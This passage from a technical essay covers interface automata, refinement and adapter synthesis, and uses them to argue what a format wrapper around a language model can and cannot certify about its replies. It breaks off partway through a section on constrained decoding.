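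The pessimistic version has technical advantages, though. It lets a designer require that a component not react to a reset in a certain state. The optimistic theory cannot express this, because it always allows an implementation to accept additional inputs and do anything afterwards. The pessimistic theory also lets designers add new actions when they refine an interface, which Lüttgen and Vogler found problematic in the optimistic one. *A generalised theory of Interface Automata, component compatibility and error* argues that a binary concept of compatibility does not scale to assemblies of many components, so it represents communication errors explicitly.

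The optimistic and pessimistic approaches agree when a pair of components has no inputs left open, because the environment cannot influence what the pair does. A till and a wrapped model that communicate only with each other are such a pair. The choice of approach matters only when a third party, such as a network, a menu server or a customer, can send messages to the pair.

### When one automaton may replace another

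De Alfaro and Henzinger define replacement by a relation called alternating simulation. Without internal actions, a state f of the new automaton refines a state g of the old one if two clauses hold:

```
inputs    for every  g --i?--> g'  there is  f --i?--> f'
          such that f' refines g'
outputs   for every  f --o!--> f'  there is  g --o!--> g'
          such that f' refines g'
```

The new automaton refines the old one if its starting state refines the old starting state. The relation is called "alternating" because the first clause begins with a step of the old automaton and the second with a step of the new one. The new component must accept everything the old one accepted, and may send only what the old one could have sent.

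These clauses do for sequences of messages what the precondition and postcondition rules do for single calls. The new component may accept more inputs than the old one, where accepting an input corresponds to a satisfied precondition, and it may have fewer permitted outputs, which correspond to the postcondition.

Henzinger extends the sender with a second service. Besides `msg`, the new sender accepts an input `once`, after which it transmits a single time and reports `ok` or `fail` without retrying. The new sender refines the old one because it handles `msg` as before and the clauses do not constrain what follows `once`, since the old automaton had no `once` transition and no existing user will send that input.

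By contrast, a hasty sender that reports `fail` after the first `nack` to an ordinary `msg` is not a refinement. The old sender could only output `send` at that point, so the hasty one violates the second clause. The rejection is justified because a single refusal is now enough to cause an error, whereas the old sender kept the user safe on any network that never refused a message twice.

Simulation, the more familiar relation, requires the old automaton to match every step of the new one, including inputs. This works for verification, where the new description should allow only behaviour that the old one allows. But it lets the new component accept fewer inputs. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that in process algebras, a component that refines another in this sense can deadlock with a partner that worked with the old component.

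The definition allows the old automaton to take internal steps, which are invisible from outside, before it matches an output. But the new component must accept an input immediately wherever the old one did. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013) explain in *Modal Interface Automata* that this is because interface automata treat an output that the receiver cannot take at once as an error.

The benefit of these definitions is a property called independent implementability. Write G ∥ H for the composition of G and H. Then:

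> If G and H are compatible, F refines G, and E refines H, then F and E are compatible, and F ∥ E refines G ∥ H.

Two teams can therefore agree on a pair of compatible interfaces, G and H, and build their halves, F and E, separately. The reason is easiest to see without internal actions. Suppose F and E run in an environment that keeps G and H from reaching any error, and F sends an action that E refuses. By the output clause, G could have sent the same action at the corresponding point. By the input clause, E accepts whatever H accepts, so H would also have refused it. G and H would then have reached an error in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

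### The component that does nothing

Alternating simulation never requires a component to send anything. Its first clause concerns only inputs, and its second only restricts the outputs that occur. Lüttgen and Vogler construct a one-state automaton, which they call BlackHole, that accepts every input forever and never produces an output. It refines every interface automaton with the same inputs and outputs. A service that accepts every order and never replies therefore conforms to the ordering service's interface.

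Two interfaces with the same actions also can never contradict each other, because BlackHole implements both. For example, if we translated Leavens and Naumann's two conflicting demands on `pick` into interface automata with different outputs, a component that never returned anything would satisfy both.

In *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski (2007) trace the problem to the way the automata mix information about who controls a transition with information about whether an implementation must have it or merely may. They show that alternating simulation always treats every input the interface offers as required and every output as optional. Making outputs optional is reasonable when they are requests to another component, since asking for less help does no harm, but not when the output is the answer to a question, because the component is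 useless without it.

Their remedy is to let the designer mark each transition as "must" or "may". In their extended version of the sender, forwarding a packet and returning the error message are both "must" transitions. Querying the hardware for the state of the link is a "may", because some implementations do not need it. For the ordering service, the designer would mark the reply as "must". This rules out BlackHole and adds a kind of liveness that the original automata cannot express.

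In the first modal theory of this kind, composition did not preserve refinement, so replacing a component with a refinement of it could produce a system that did not refine the old one. Independent implementability was meant to rule this out. Lüttgen and Vogler fixed the problem in 2013 with a theory that keeps required outputs and also lets a designer impose several interfaces on one component. That theory can expose contradictory demands, because a component that produces no output no longer satisfies them all.

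### What it costs to check

At the end of his fourth lecture, Henzinger draws two interfaces side by side, a more detailed interface beneath each, and a piece of code at the bottom of each column. The drawing calls for three checks, with very different costs:

| Check | What it compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | the two interfaces | linear or quadratic |
| Refinement | an interface and a more detailed one | quadratic |
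| Conformance | code and its interface | undecidable |

The time needed to check compatibility depends on the type of game. Solving a safety game, in which the environment only has to avoid errors, takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. Solving a Büchi game, in which something must also happen infinitely often, takes quadratic time. To check refinement, the algorithm starts by assuming that every state of one automaton refines every state of the other, then removes pairs that violate a clause until no remaining pair does. This takes time quadratic in the combined size of the two automata.

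"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and every interface. Henzinger's group built two tools: CHIC, which checks whether interfaces are compatible, and BLAST, which checks C programs. Henzinger reports that BLAST can handle more than 100,000 lines of code. Such tools settle many cases, but for some programs they will run out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

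The first two checks don't examine the code, so, as with behavioural subtyping, their results hold for a running system only if each piece of code also conforms to its interface. A team that writes its own component can argue for conformance as it writes, or run a tool on the source. A buyer who receives a compiled program or access to a remote service, without a proof of conformance, can still run the first two checks but has to trust that the code conforms to its interface.

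A language model is in this condition. The undecidability result concerns programs in general, whereas a fixed network with limits on the length of its input and reply stops after a bounded number of steps, so one could in principle try every input. But there are far too many possible prompts to try, and BLAST's methods were made for C code, where a condition in the source often corresponds to a condition in the requirement, and network weights have no such correspondence.

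A buyer also can't easily establish alternating simulation by watching the component from outside. Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, show that the relation is too strong for this. It compares hidden states one by one, and can distinguish components that are difficult to tell apart with any realistic test. The problem disappears if the same sequence of actions always leads to the same state, but this isn't true of many components, including a model that samples its replies at random.

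Janssen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker relation, based on what an observer can record. The observer exchanges messages with the component until the component refuses an input or the observer decides to stop. A single record that the specification does not allow shows that the component does not conform. Establishing conformance is harder because it requires that the component can never produce such a record, and the observer has seen only some of the records it can produce.

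### What the order of messages leaves out

An interface automaton specifies the order of actions but not their meaning, so a component proved to conform to one may still do the wrong thing. In the example, `ok` is only a label, so a sender that transmitted a garbled message, received an `ack` and reported `ok` would have the same automaton as one that transmitted the message correctly.

The ordering service's automaton has two states. It accepts an order and then sends a reply, so it allows the fries with cheese sauce. A designer could replace the single output with three, one for each status, but the automaton would have to allow all three after any order, because its transitions do not depend on the order's text. A separate input for every possible sentence would solve this only in theory, because someone would have to decide which reply is right for each sentence, which amounts to writing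 the postcondition again.

Several researchers have combined the order of messages with statements about content. *Web Service Interfaces* (Beyer, Chakrabarti and Henzinger, 2005) separates three kinds of constraint on the users of a service. Signature constraints cover methods and types, protocol constraints cover the order of calls, and consistency constraints are logical conditions on which calls and output values may occur together in a conversation. Chouali, Mountassir and Mouelhi add the meaning of actions to interface automata, so one check can cover signatures, semantics and protocol.

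*A Theory of Synchronous Relational Interfaces* (Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues, 2010) goes further by adding contracts that relate output values to input values. These contracts may also depend on everything observed so far. One could write the restaurant's postcondition *Q(u, r)* as such a contract if somebody first stated precisely what a sentence orders. The interface would then specify what the restaurant wants, but the third check would be no easier, because the code or the model would have to conform to a more demanding interface.

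## What can an adapter repair, and what must already be true?

Two components that fail a compatibility check may still be usable together. If they differ only in how they name, group or order their messages, an engineer can leave both unchanged and place a protocol adapter between them. Writing adapters by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them automatically.

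### "Functionally compatible" applications

Yellin and Strom proposed such a method in *Interfaces, Protocols, and the Semi-Automatic Construction of Software Adaptors* (1994) and returned to it in *Protocol specifications and component adaptors* (1997). They add a protocol, which specifies the order of messages, to each application's interface. Programmers usually leave this order implicit in the code or mention it in a comment. Once the interface includes it, a program can find errors that a type checker misses.

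Motahari Nezhad, Benatallah and colleagues (2007), in *Semi-Automated Adaptation of Service Interactions*, describe two errors that can occur when services interact. An unspecified reception is a message that the other side isn't expecting, as in the error states of interface automata. If the message is only early, the adapter can store it until the other side is ready. In what they call a deadlock, both sides are waiting to receive, so storing messages doesn't help. Suppose a client sends `a` and then waits for `ack`, while the service receives `a` and then waits for `b` before sending `ack`. Neither side has sent the message the other is waiting for, so the adapter would have to construct `ack` or `b` itself.

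Yellin and Strom generate the adapter from an interface mapping, in which the developer describes how the two interfaces correspond. Kell (2008) explains in *A Survey of Practical Software Adaptation Techniques* that the mapping is only a partial description, and that the tool works out a complete adapter from the mapping and the two protocols. Yellin and Strom also discuss what makes an adapter well formed.

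Their method is for applications whose interfaces are "functionally compatible but type- and protocol-incompatible". It assumes that one application does what the other needs, which a developer cannot establish from the protocols or the mapping. If the text editor needs a stack for its undo command but receives a queue, a developer can map the editor's two calls to the queue's, and the protocols will agree, but undo will still reverse the oldest edit. An adapter could fix this only by storing the edits itself, which would make it the stack and leave the queue unnecessary.

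### Messages that nobody sent

Early adapter generators left out any interaction that ended in deadlock. Motahari Nezhad and colleagues found that many real services deadlock with each other and that some of these deadlocks can be repaired. In their main example, a shop switches from one checkout service, XWebCheckOut, to Google Checkout. After placing an order, the shop's program waits for an `AddOrderResponse`, which Google never sends. Google meanwhile waits for the shop to acknowledge a notification, but the shop's program has no such message. An adapter can easily construct both missing messages, because the response is empty and the acknowledgement contains only a serial number that Google has already sent in the notification.

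Their tool estimates the probability that an adapter can construct each missing message, and here it is 1 for both. That estimate concerns the content of the messages, but an acknowledgement also signals to Google that the shop has noted the order. If the adapter sends the acknowledgement and discards the notification, the exchange finishes even though the shop's program never received the notification. The tool also suggests filling a required field with a default from the list of permitted values, which keeps the conversation going whether or not the value is true. Motahari Nezhad and colleagues leave the final decision to the developer because it depends on the meaning of the messages.

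Even matching a message to its counterpart takes more than comparing data formats. The shop's order request had a similarity score of 0.55 with Google's order notification, but only 0.29 with Google's `Place-Order` message, the correct match. The tool ruled out the notification only because Google sends notifications and the shop needed a message that Google receives.

### A producer that pauses and a consumer that cannot wait

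Passerone, de Alfaro and colleagues (2002), in *Convertibility Verification and Converter Synthesis*, work through a small example from start to finish. A producer sends data in two parts, `a` and `b`, and may pause for any number of clock cycles between them. The consumer also takes two parts, written `A` and `B` here, but it must receive `B` in the cycle immediately after `A`. With a dash for a cycle in which nothing is sent, the protocols are:

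```
producer            consumer
0 -- -  --> 0       0 -- -  --> 0
0 -- a  --> 1       0 -- A  --> 1
1 -- -  --> 1       1 -- B  --> 0
1 -- b  --> 0
```

The two are incompatible as they stand. Before anyone can build a converter, which is what Passerone and colleagues call a protocol adapter, someone has to decide what a proper conversion is. They write this down as a third automaton, the specification. In their example, the converter may not lose or duplicate a part, must keep the order, and may store at most one part at a time. Each label below gives what the converter receives and what it sends in the same cycle:

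```
empty     -/- --> empty      a/- --> holds a    a/A --> empty
          b/- --> holds b    b/B --> empty
holds a   -/- --> holds a    -/A --> empty
          a/A --> holds a    b/A --> holds b
holds b   -/- --> holds b    -/B --> empty
          a/B --> holds a    b/B --> holds b
```

Any combination missing from the list breaks the specification. For example, `-/B` is missing from the first state because the converter would be sending a part it never received, and `b/-` is missing from the second state because the converter would hold two parts. The designer needs this specification in addition to the two protocols, because a converter that discarded everything it received would satisfy both of them. The consumer's protocol allows the consumer to wait forever for its first part.

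### Removing the illegal transitions

The next step is to combine the three automata. Each combined state consists of the states of the producer, the consumer and the specification, and the initial state is (0, 0, empty). When the producer sends `a`, the converter can pass it on at once or store it.

If the converter passes `a` on, the combined state becomes (1, 1, empty), where the consumer accepts only `B`. This works if the producer sends `b` immediately. If the producer pauses, the converter has to send `B` to satisfy the consumer, but the specification forbids that because no `b` has arrived. Deleting only the illegal transition would leave the converter with no reaction to a pause in that state, so the design would work only if the producer never paused there. The producer's protocol doesn't rule out a pause, and the converter's designer cannot change the producer. Passerone and colleagues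 therefore delete a transition only if another one with the same input remains. None remains here, so they remove the whole state, and the converter can no longer pass `a` on at once.

If the converter stores `a`, the combined state is (1, 0, holds a). The converter can sit out any pause here. When `b` arrives, it sends `A` and stores `b`, and in the following cycle it sends `B`. By then the producer may already have started the next transfer, in which case the converter stores the new `a` in the same cycle. No illegal transitions remain, and the converter is complete:

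```
empty     -/- --> empty      a/- --> holds a
holds a   -/- --> holds a    b/A --> holds b
holds b   -/B --> empty      a/B --> holds a
```

The following run has a pause of two cycles in the first transfer and none in the second:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer sends | a | – | – | b | a | b | – |
| Converter sends | – | – | – | A | B | A | B |
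| Converter then holds | a | a | a | b | a | b | – |

### The converter as a winning strategy

Passerone and colleagues then restate the procedure as a game between the converter and the producer, related to the game that decides compatibility between interface automata. In each round, the producer chooses any symbol that its protocol allows, and the converter chooses a rule that determines what to send in response to each possible symbol. The converter loses if it reaches a state in which no rule satisfies both the consumer's protocol and the specification. A winning strategy assigns a rule to each state so that the converter never loses, whatever the producer does.

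To find one, let U₀ be the set of combined states in which the converter has at least one permitted rule, and compute smaller and smaller sets:

```
Cpre(U)  =  states with a rule f such that, for every symbol m
            the producer may send, the next state is in U
U_(k+1)  =  U_0 ∩ Cpre(U_k)
```

A state belongs to U_k if the converter can keep meeting the specification for at least k more rounds from it. The computation stops when the set no longer changes. If the starting state is still in the set, the converter can meet the specification by always choosing a rule that keeps the state in the set. Otherwise no converter can meet the specification.

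The example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combined states, six of which are in U₀. The first pass leaves three, and the second changes nothing, so the finished converter has these three states. If the specification allowed no storage, the starting state would be removed, because the converter would have to pass `a` on at once and would lose at the first pause.

The same computation thus decides whether a converter exists and, if one does, constructs it, in time proportional to the size of the game. Because of the order of the quantifiers in Cpre, the converter needs one rule that works for every symbol the producer may send, and the producer's protocol alone determines which symbols those are.

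### Same order, different values

Nothing in these automata connects the content of `a` with the content of `A`. Passerone and colleagues note that the two hold the same value only "in the interpretation of the designer", and that the specification fixes only the order in which symbols arrive and leave. A converter that received 17 as `a` and sent 71 as `A` would therefore satisfy it.

If the automata included the values, the synthesis would produce a converter that translates data as well. But the number of states would grow rapidly, which Passerone and colleagues call state explosion. If each part is an 8-bit number, "holds a" becomes 256 states, one for each value, and so does "holds b", so the specification grows from 3 states to 513. With 32-bit numbers, it has more than eight billion.

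The specification also contains no liveness property, so it forbids the converter to lose a part but allows it to hold one forever. Passerone and colleagues show how to add a requirement of eventual delivery, but this makes the game harder, and the strategy may need to depend on earlier rounds. With the producer above, no converter could meet that requirement, because the producer may send `a` and then pause forever, and the converter cannot send `A` until it has a `b` to follow it. A converter could meet the requirement only if the producer were guaranteed to send each `b` eventually.

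### Mappings that include data

Bracciali, Brogi and Canal (2005), in *A formal approach to component adaptation*, connect the values through the mapping. Suppose one component sends a user name and a password in separate messages, and its partner expects both in one. The developer writes a single rule:

```
usr!(me), pass!(pwd)  <>  login?(me, pwd)
```

A parameter name stands for the same value wherever it occurs in the mapping, so the adapter must keep `me` until `pwd` arrives and can send `login` only once it has both. According to Bracciali and colleagues, Yellin and Strom's mappings could relate only one message to one message.

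A program then searches for an adapter that never deadlocks with the two components and that respects every correspondence and data dependency in the mapping. The search begins with an empty adapter. Wherever the components are stuck, it adds an action that the mapping allows and that lets them continue, and it backtracks from dead ends.

This fixes the gap between `a` and `A` as long as the developer has paired the right values. The notation has only two types of parameter, one for communication links and one for all other data, so a name and a password have the same type. If the developer had written `login?(pwd, me)` by mistake, the search would still succeed, and the adapter would send the password as the user name.

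Other choices in a mapping depend on the intended meaning of a message. In another example from the same paper, a printing service expects a document together with a number of copies, while its client sends `setCopies` and `print` as separate messages. One mapping lets a single `setCopies` apply to several documents, and another requires a new `setCopies` for each document. Suppose the client sets three copies, prints a document and then prints a second one. Under the first mapping, the service also prints three copies of the second document. The client's designer may have wanted that or may have expected the number to return to one, and the order of messages is the same in both cases.

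### Preconditions and postconditions on messages

Chouali, Mouelhi and Mountassir have tried to bring such meaning into the check. In *Component Design and Adaptation Based on Behavioral Contracts*, they attach a precondition and a postcondition to each action of an interface automaton. Their example is again a login, but here the client sends everything in one action, `login`, and the server expects two, `usr` and `pass`:

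| | Client: `login` | Server: `usr` and `pass` |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | name of 2 to 20 characters, password of 8 to 10 | name of 2 to 30 characters, password of 6 to 10 |
| Postcondition | `exist` is 0 or 1 | `exist` is 0 or 1 |

The mapping passes the check if the client's precondition implies the server's preconditions taken together, and the server's postconditions imply the client's. Liskov and Wing require the same implications between a supertype and its subtype, with the client here as the supertype. The server accepts every name and password that the client may send, so the mapping passes. If the client allowed passwords of 12 characters, the mapping would fail, and the method would not build an adapter.

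The annotations determine whether to build the adapter but don't affect how it is built. To build it, Chouali and colleagues reuse the algorithm from their earlier *Adapting Component Behaviours using Interface Automata*, which uses only names and the order of messages.

What the check establishes depends on what the conditions specify, and in this example they specify little. A server that admits anybody by returning 1 for every login satisfies the postcondition. Later in the conversation, the client requests a file and sends a flag `read`, which the mapping connects to the server's flag `readonly`. Both preconditions require only that the flag is 0 or 1. If the two designers had given 0 and 1 opposite meanings, the check would still pass, but a client's request to read the file would open it for writing.

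Stronger conditions would catch both faults, if someone wrote them. The login postcondition would have to mention the server's list of users and relate the answer to the name. For the flags, each side would have to define its codes in a shared vocabulary.

### Who vouches for the annotations?

In all of these methods, people supply the descriptions. Kell observes that even the techniques that synthesize an adapter start from a hand-written specification. Chouali and colleagues take the preconditions and postconditions as given, and their method never checks them against the components' code.

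Haack, Howard and colleagues, in *Fully Automatic Adaptation of Software Components Based on Semantic Specifications*, are unusually explicit about this. Their tool, AxML, works on modules in the programming language Standard ML and lets programmers add axioms to an interface. For example, an axiom for a general sorting function states that, if the given ordering is linear, the result is sorted and contains the same elements as the input. When a program needs a function that sorts integers, AxML looks for a simple combination of existing functions that provably satisfies the request, and it generates this wrapper:

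```
val sort = Sort.sort Int.leq
```

The proof treats words such as "sorted" only as symbols, so AxML does not need their meaning. AxML checks that the module has the right types but deliberately does not check that the code satisfies the axioms, which Haack and colleagues call the programmer's responsibility. They write that adaptation preserves semantic correctness "if it already holds". If the general function silently dropped duplicates, the integer version would too, and both interfaces would still contain the axiom that rules this out. AxML can also refuse to regenerate a wrapper when a new version of a module behaves differently, but only if somebody has recorded the change in the interface. Haack and colleagues contrast their design with work in Nuprl, a system for constructing formal proofs, where a module must contain a proof of each axiom.

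The buyer of a black box cannot supply such a proof, and researchers who work on black boxes usually still start from the 1997 premise that the components have the required functionality. Canal and Salaün, in *Model-Based Adaptation of Software Communicating via FIFO Buffers*, describe their method as one for components "whose individual functionality is as required for the new system". Bennaceur and Issarny, in *Automated Synthesis of Mediators to Support Component Interoperability*, build mediators between "functionally-compatible components".

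In Canal and Salaün's method, the only manual step is writing the adaptation contract, their counterpart of the interface mapping. They warn that with an inadequate contract, the components will not work together correctly through the resulting adapter, for instance because it avoids a deadlock by discarding interactions the designer expected. Their tools return counterexamples that help the designer revise the contract, but these concern differences in message sequences.

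### What "correct by construction" is relative to

Passerone and colleagues call their converter correct by construction and, a little later, "correct relative to the specification". The guarantee is real. Nobody has to test whether the three-state converter loses a part during a long pause, because the synthesis has already covered every pause the producer can make. But it rests on descriptions that the synthesis takes as input:

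- each component behaves as its protocol describes;
- the specification or mapping expresses what the designer wants;
- any preconditions and postconditions are true of the code.

If the first of these fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the producer breaks its protocol and sends a second `a` before any `b`. The winning strategy doesn't have to handle this case, so Passerone and colleagues choose the converter's response arbitrarily. In their version the converter sends nothing, and because it can store only one part, it loses one of the two.

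The algorithm doesn't take functional compatibility as an input, so it would return the same converter even if the producer followed its protocol but filled `a` and `b` with random numbers.

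## What does a format adapter certify about the model inside?

A format adapter around a language model is in much the same position as that converter. It turns a customer's utterance *u* into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model, and turns the text that comes back into a reply *r* for the till. Write `pre` for the first translation, `post` for the second and M for the model. The composite then computes

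```
C(u) = post( M( pre(u) ) )
```

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, describe model calls in nearly the same form, where a template turns the program's state into a request and a model answers it. They observe that the postcondition of such a call "never holds by construction" and holds only where the program checks it. A short proof shows exactly what holds for format adapters.

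The proof assumes that `pre` is injective, meaning that different utterances always produce different prompts. This is true of any wrapper that pastes the customer's sentence into a template. The proof also assumes that the wrapper is a format adapter, meaning that `post` receives only the model's text and not *u*. Let R be the set of all replies that `post` can return.

### Whatever follows from the wrapper must hold for every model

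Suppose a developer has read all of the wrapper's code and knows nothing about M. The developer can conclude something about the composite only if it would be true with any model in M's place. So the wrapper alone certifies a property if the composite has that property for every M. Very few properties pass this test, because of the following fact:

> For every function f from utterances to R, there is a model M for which the composite is f.

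The proof constructs M:

1. For each reply *r* in R, pick a text t(*r*) that `post` turns into *r*. There is at least one, because R contains only what `post` can return.
2. Since `pre` is injective, each prompt that the wrapper sends comes from exactly one utterance *u*.
3. Let M answer the prompt pre(*u*) with the text t(f(*u*)), and answer all other prompts in any way.
4. Then C(*u*) = post(t(f(*u*))) = f(*u*).

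Some requirements, like the restaurant's postcondition, relate an utterance *u* to a reply *r*. The wrapper certifies such a requirement Q(*u*, *r*) only if Q holds for every utterance paired with every reply in R. If Q fails for even one pair, such as the dairy-free customer's request and the fries with cheese sauce, then a model that returns the text for those fries to every customer produces a composite that violates Q.

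Every model therefore gets the same certificate, so the certificate cannot help anyone choose between them. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) demonstrates this in practice with an enterprise assistant. When different models composed its answers, the structure of the answers and their references to sources varied and sometimes fell short. The checks in the surrounding code, such as the one against leaking internal traces, stayed intact whichever model was used. That is a good property in a wrapper, but a developer who looked only at those checks could not tell the models apart.

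Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, postulates that two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. If the contract covers only the format and the wrapper enforces it, a capable model is equivalent in this sense to the one that sells every customer cheese-sauce fries.

Developers would not install that second model. They would choose M because they know that it is a trained language model, that it did well on other tasks, and perhaps that it handled some trial orders correctly. This may be good evidence about M, but none of it comes from the wrapper. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) requires a specified task domain, a correct encoding and parser, and an argument that the service completes and answers correctly on all inputs before a model service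 is treated as an exact answerer of yes-or-no questions. Of these, a format adapter supplies the encoding and the parser.

### Ten utterances and three statuses

There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways for a model to assign one of the three statuses to each of ten utterances, and the wrapper lets all of these behaviours through. If each utterance has exactly one correct status, only one of the behaviours is entirely correct. Another 20 get one utterance wrong, 180 get two wrong, and 1,024 get all ten wrong.

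If an unparseable reply counts as a fourth possible outcome, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible behaviours. The format check excludes about 94% of them, all of which contain at least one unparseable reply. The 59,048 behaviours that are well-formed throughout but wrong somewhere all remain.

These numbers count possibilities but do not measure how likely each one is. Training makes some behaviours far more probable than others, and a good model may well produce the right one.

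### Models that sample, remember or fail to answer

The argument so far assumes that M gives one fixed answer to each prompt. If M samples its replies, it has a probability distribution over texts for each prompt, and by the same construction the composite can have any distribution over R for each utterance. This also rules out weaker guarantees such as "correct with probability at least 0.9", which would have to hold for every M, including one that returns the wrong fries with probability 1. For a random service, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* requires a model of the randomness and a quantified error guarantee, and the wrapper's code contains neither.

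A model may also remember earlier prompts, or the provider may replace it between calls. Because `pre` is injective, different sequences of utterances produce different sequences of prompts, so the composite can follow any rule that assigns a reply to each history of utterances. Under one such rule, the composite answers the first thousand orders correctly and rejects every later one.

Retry loops don't change the result. A model that writes well-formed text at the first attempt never triggers the loop, so it could still implement any function whose outputs are well-formed replies. A timeout adds a guarantee about response time. If the wrapper waits ten seconds and then returns an error, the till gets a response within about ten seconds even if the model never answers. The wrapper can certify this for every M because it supplies both the clock and the error.

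### Robust satisfaction

Computer scientists who verify hardware and protocols have long used tests that cover every possible partner a system could have. In *Robust satisfaction*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) study open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment. An open system robustly satisfies a property if the property holds no matter which other open system it is combined with, including those with infinitely many states. Here the wrapper is the open system, and the customers and the model together form its environment.

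Their paper also explains why a format certificate is easy to obtain. For properties of single runs, such as "every reply is well-formed", robust satisfaction is equivalent to ordinary satisfaction, so checking the wrapper by itself is enough.

Properties about what remains possible are different, because they can hold for a component alone and fail when it is combined with another. Kupferman and Vardi use the example of a cash machine that takes deposits and pays out withdrawals. On its own, the machine can always reach a state in which it takes in money, but it never does so if its customers only make withdrawals. Similarly, a developer who sees code for `accepted` in the ordering service's wrapper may infer that customers can always order something, but if the model inside rejects everyone, the till never receives an accepted order.

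Kupferman and Vardi prove that if some environment causes a property to fail, a finite environment does too. For a format adapter and a requirement like Q, the model's part of such an environment can be as simple as a model that always returns the same text.

### Behavioural subtyping, interface automata and adapter theory

A format adapter implements the renaming map and the abstraction function in Liskov and Wing's definition. It satisfies the signature rule because it accepts any sentence, returns one of the three statuses, and can catch the parser's exceptions before they reach the till. If it accepts every utterance that the old rules accepted, it also satisfies the precondition rule.

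The postcondition rule is the obstacle. The only postcondition anybody can state for the composite is that *r* belongs to R, so the rule requires

```
r is in R   ⇒   Q(u, r)
```

for every acceptable *u*, and the fries with cheese sauce refute this. Liskov and Wing could call the rest of a subtype proof trivial once they had the abstraction function because the stack came with a postcondition of its own. An unknown model has none, and the translations have nothing to translate.

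Some callers need only R. If the restaurant wants made-up orders to test how many the till can process in an hour, any valid order will do. Any well-typed output then satisfies the caller's postcondition, so a format adapter around any model is a behavioural subtype of the component it replaces, provided it also returns in time. Such callers are rare, because most programs call a model to get an answer that depends on the question.

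In interface automata, the model's text is an input to the wrapper. If the wrapper has no transition for malformed text, its designer has assumed that the model never sends any. Faella and Legay (2009) also describe this use of missing inputs. The optimistic definition requires only that some environment avoid errors, and a model that always writes valid JSON would be one. But the developer has to join the wrapper to the actual model, whose text is an output. Henzinger's marking procedure follows outputs backwards because no environment can prevent them. If the model may send malformed text after a prompt, and the wrapper has no transition for it, the procedure marks states back to the one just after an order arrives. It stops there because the order is an input, which the environment can withhold. The wrapper and the model are then compatible only in an environment that never sends an order.

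The only safe automaton for an unknown model is one that accepts any prompt and may then send any text. The wrapper must therefore have a transition for every text, even if some transitions lead only to a retry or an error. Every model that accepts prompts refines this automaton, so by independent implementability such a wrapper is compatible with whichever of these models the developer installs. The wrapper can thus certify protocol compatibility and, with a timeout, guarantee one reply per order. This leaves undetermined which status follows which order, because the automaton assumes nothing about the text the model sends.

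Passerone and colleagues remark that when interfaces specify only value types, adapters are "simply type converters", which describes a format adapter well. Their game also shows when such a converter could do more. The converter must win against everything the sender's protocol permits, and an unknown model may send any text. The converter wins easily if the specification requires only well-formed replies, but if the specification requires Q, the converter loses as soon as the model sends the same text for two utterances that have no correct reply in common.

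A format adapter can therefore certify Q only if one fixed reply would be correct for every utterance. For example, a wrapper that replies `rejected_safety` to every utterance certifies that the service never accepts an order that conflicts with a stated allergy, but the restaurant would sell nothing. To certify anything more useful, a developer has to assume that the model already does the job. Yellin and Strom made that assumption explicit when they limited their method to "functionally compatible" applications.

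### How much can a stricter schema exclude?

Developers can make R smaller by tightening the schema. If the schema permits only the seven product codes on Li's menu, the wrapper will not pass on an invented milkshake. This is a guarantee about content, and it holds for every M. Weng and colleagues describe a similar check, which confirms that a tool call names a tool the program offered.

A schema can shrink R only so far, though. It has to keep every reply that would be correct for some customer, or the service would turn away legitimate orders. *On Relational Interfaces* (Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues, 2009) defines this limit. From a contract that relates inputs to outputs, it derives an output guarantee, which requires only that the output would be allowed for *some* input. For example, if a component receives a number n ≥ 0 and must return n + 1, its output guarantee is that the result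 is at least 1. Returning 7 in response to 3 satisfies that guarantee, even though the contract requires 4. Many earlier interface theories could state only separate conditions on the inputs and the outputs.

For the restaurant, the strictest schema that loses no customers accepts *r* whenever there is some utterance *u* with Q(*u*, *r*). Fries with cheese sauce pass, because another customer may order exactly that. Applied to the parts of the restaurant's postcondition, the limit gives the following:

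| Requirement | Can a format adapter certify it? |
|---|---|
| The status is one of the three | yes |
| The list of items is empty unless the status is `accepted` | yes |
| Every item is on the menu | yes, if the schema contains the current menu |
| The items are those the customer asked for | no |
| No item conflicts with an allergy or diet the customer stated | no |
| The status fits the reason for refusing an order | no |

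A rule that checks only the reply can enforce part of the allergy requirement. Li's format has a field for the constraints that the customer stated, so the rule could reject any reply that lists "no dairy" there and cheese sauce among the items. This would catch a model that recorded the constraint and then violated it, which may be useful. But a model that leaves the field empty would pass, because the wrapper cannot detect that the field should have contained something.

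*DATUM* (2026), a system for checking a model's spatial reasoning, has contracts much richer than a usual schema. For instance, a number the model claims must appear in the quotation that accompanies it. The paper nevertheless states that "Contracts check form, not meaning."

Developers often write the missing requirements into the prompt instead, for example "never accept an order that conflicts with the customer's diet". This changes `pre` but leaves it injective, so the proof still applies and the model in step 3 ignores the instruction. Weng and colleagues call such a constraint "prompt-only" and rank it below one that code checks, because it fails whenever the model errs or the input contains a contrary instruction. In the 40 open-source agent systems they studied, 67% of the constraints on the prompt phase were prompt-only.

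The instruction may still help a particular model a great deal. Even field names can matter. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats their wording as a form of instruction and measures its effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who renames a field to suit the parser may therefore also change the model's answers, while the certificate stays the same.

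### Constrained decoding

At each step of constrained decoding, the provider removes the tokens (pieces of text) that the grammar forbids and scales up the probabilities of the rest. People might hope this pushes the model towards correct replies.

It sometimes does, and Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove when. Let y* be the correct answer and P(y*) the probability that the model writes it without constraints. At each step along y*, let Z be the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens, and let Z* be the product of these shares. If the grammar permits y*, its probability under constrained decoding is

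```
P(y*) / Z*
```

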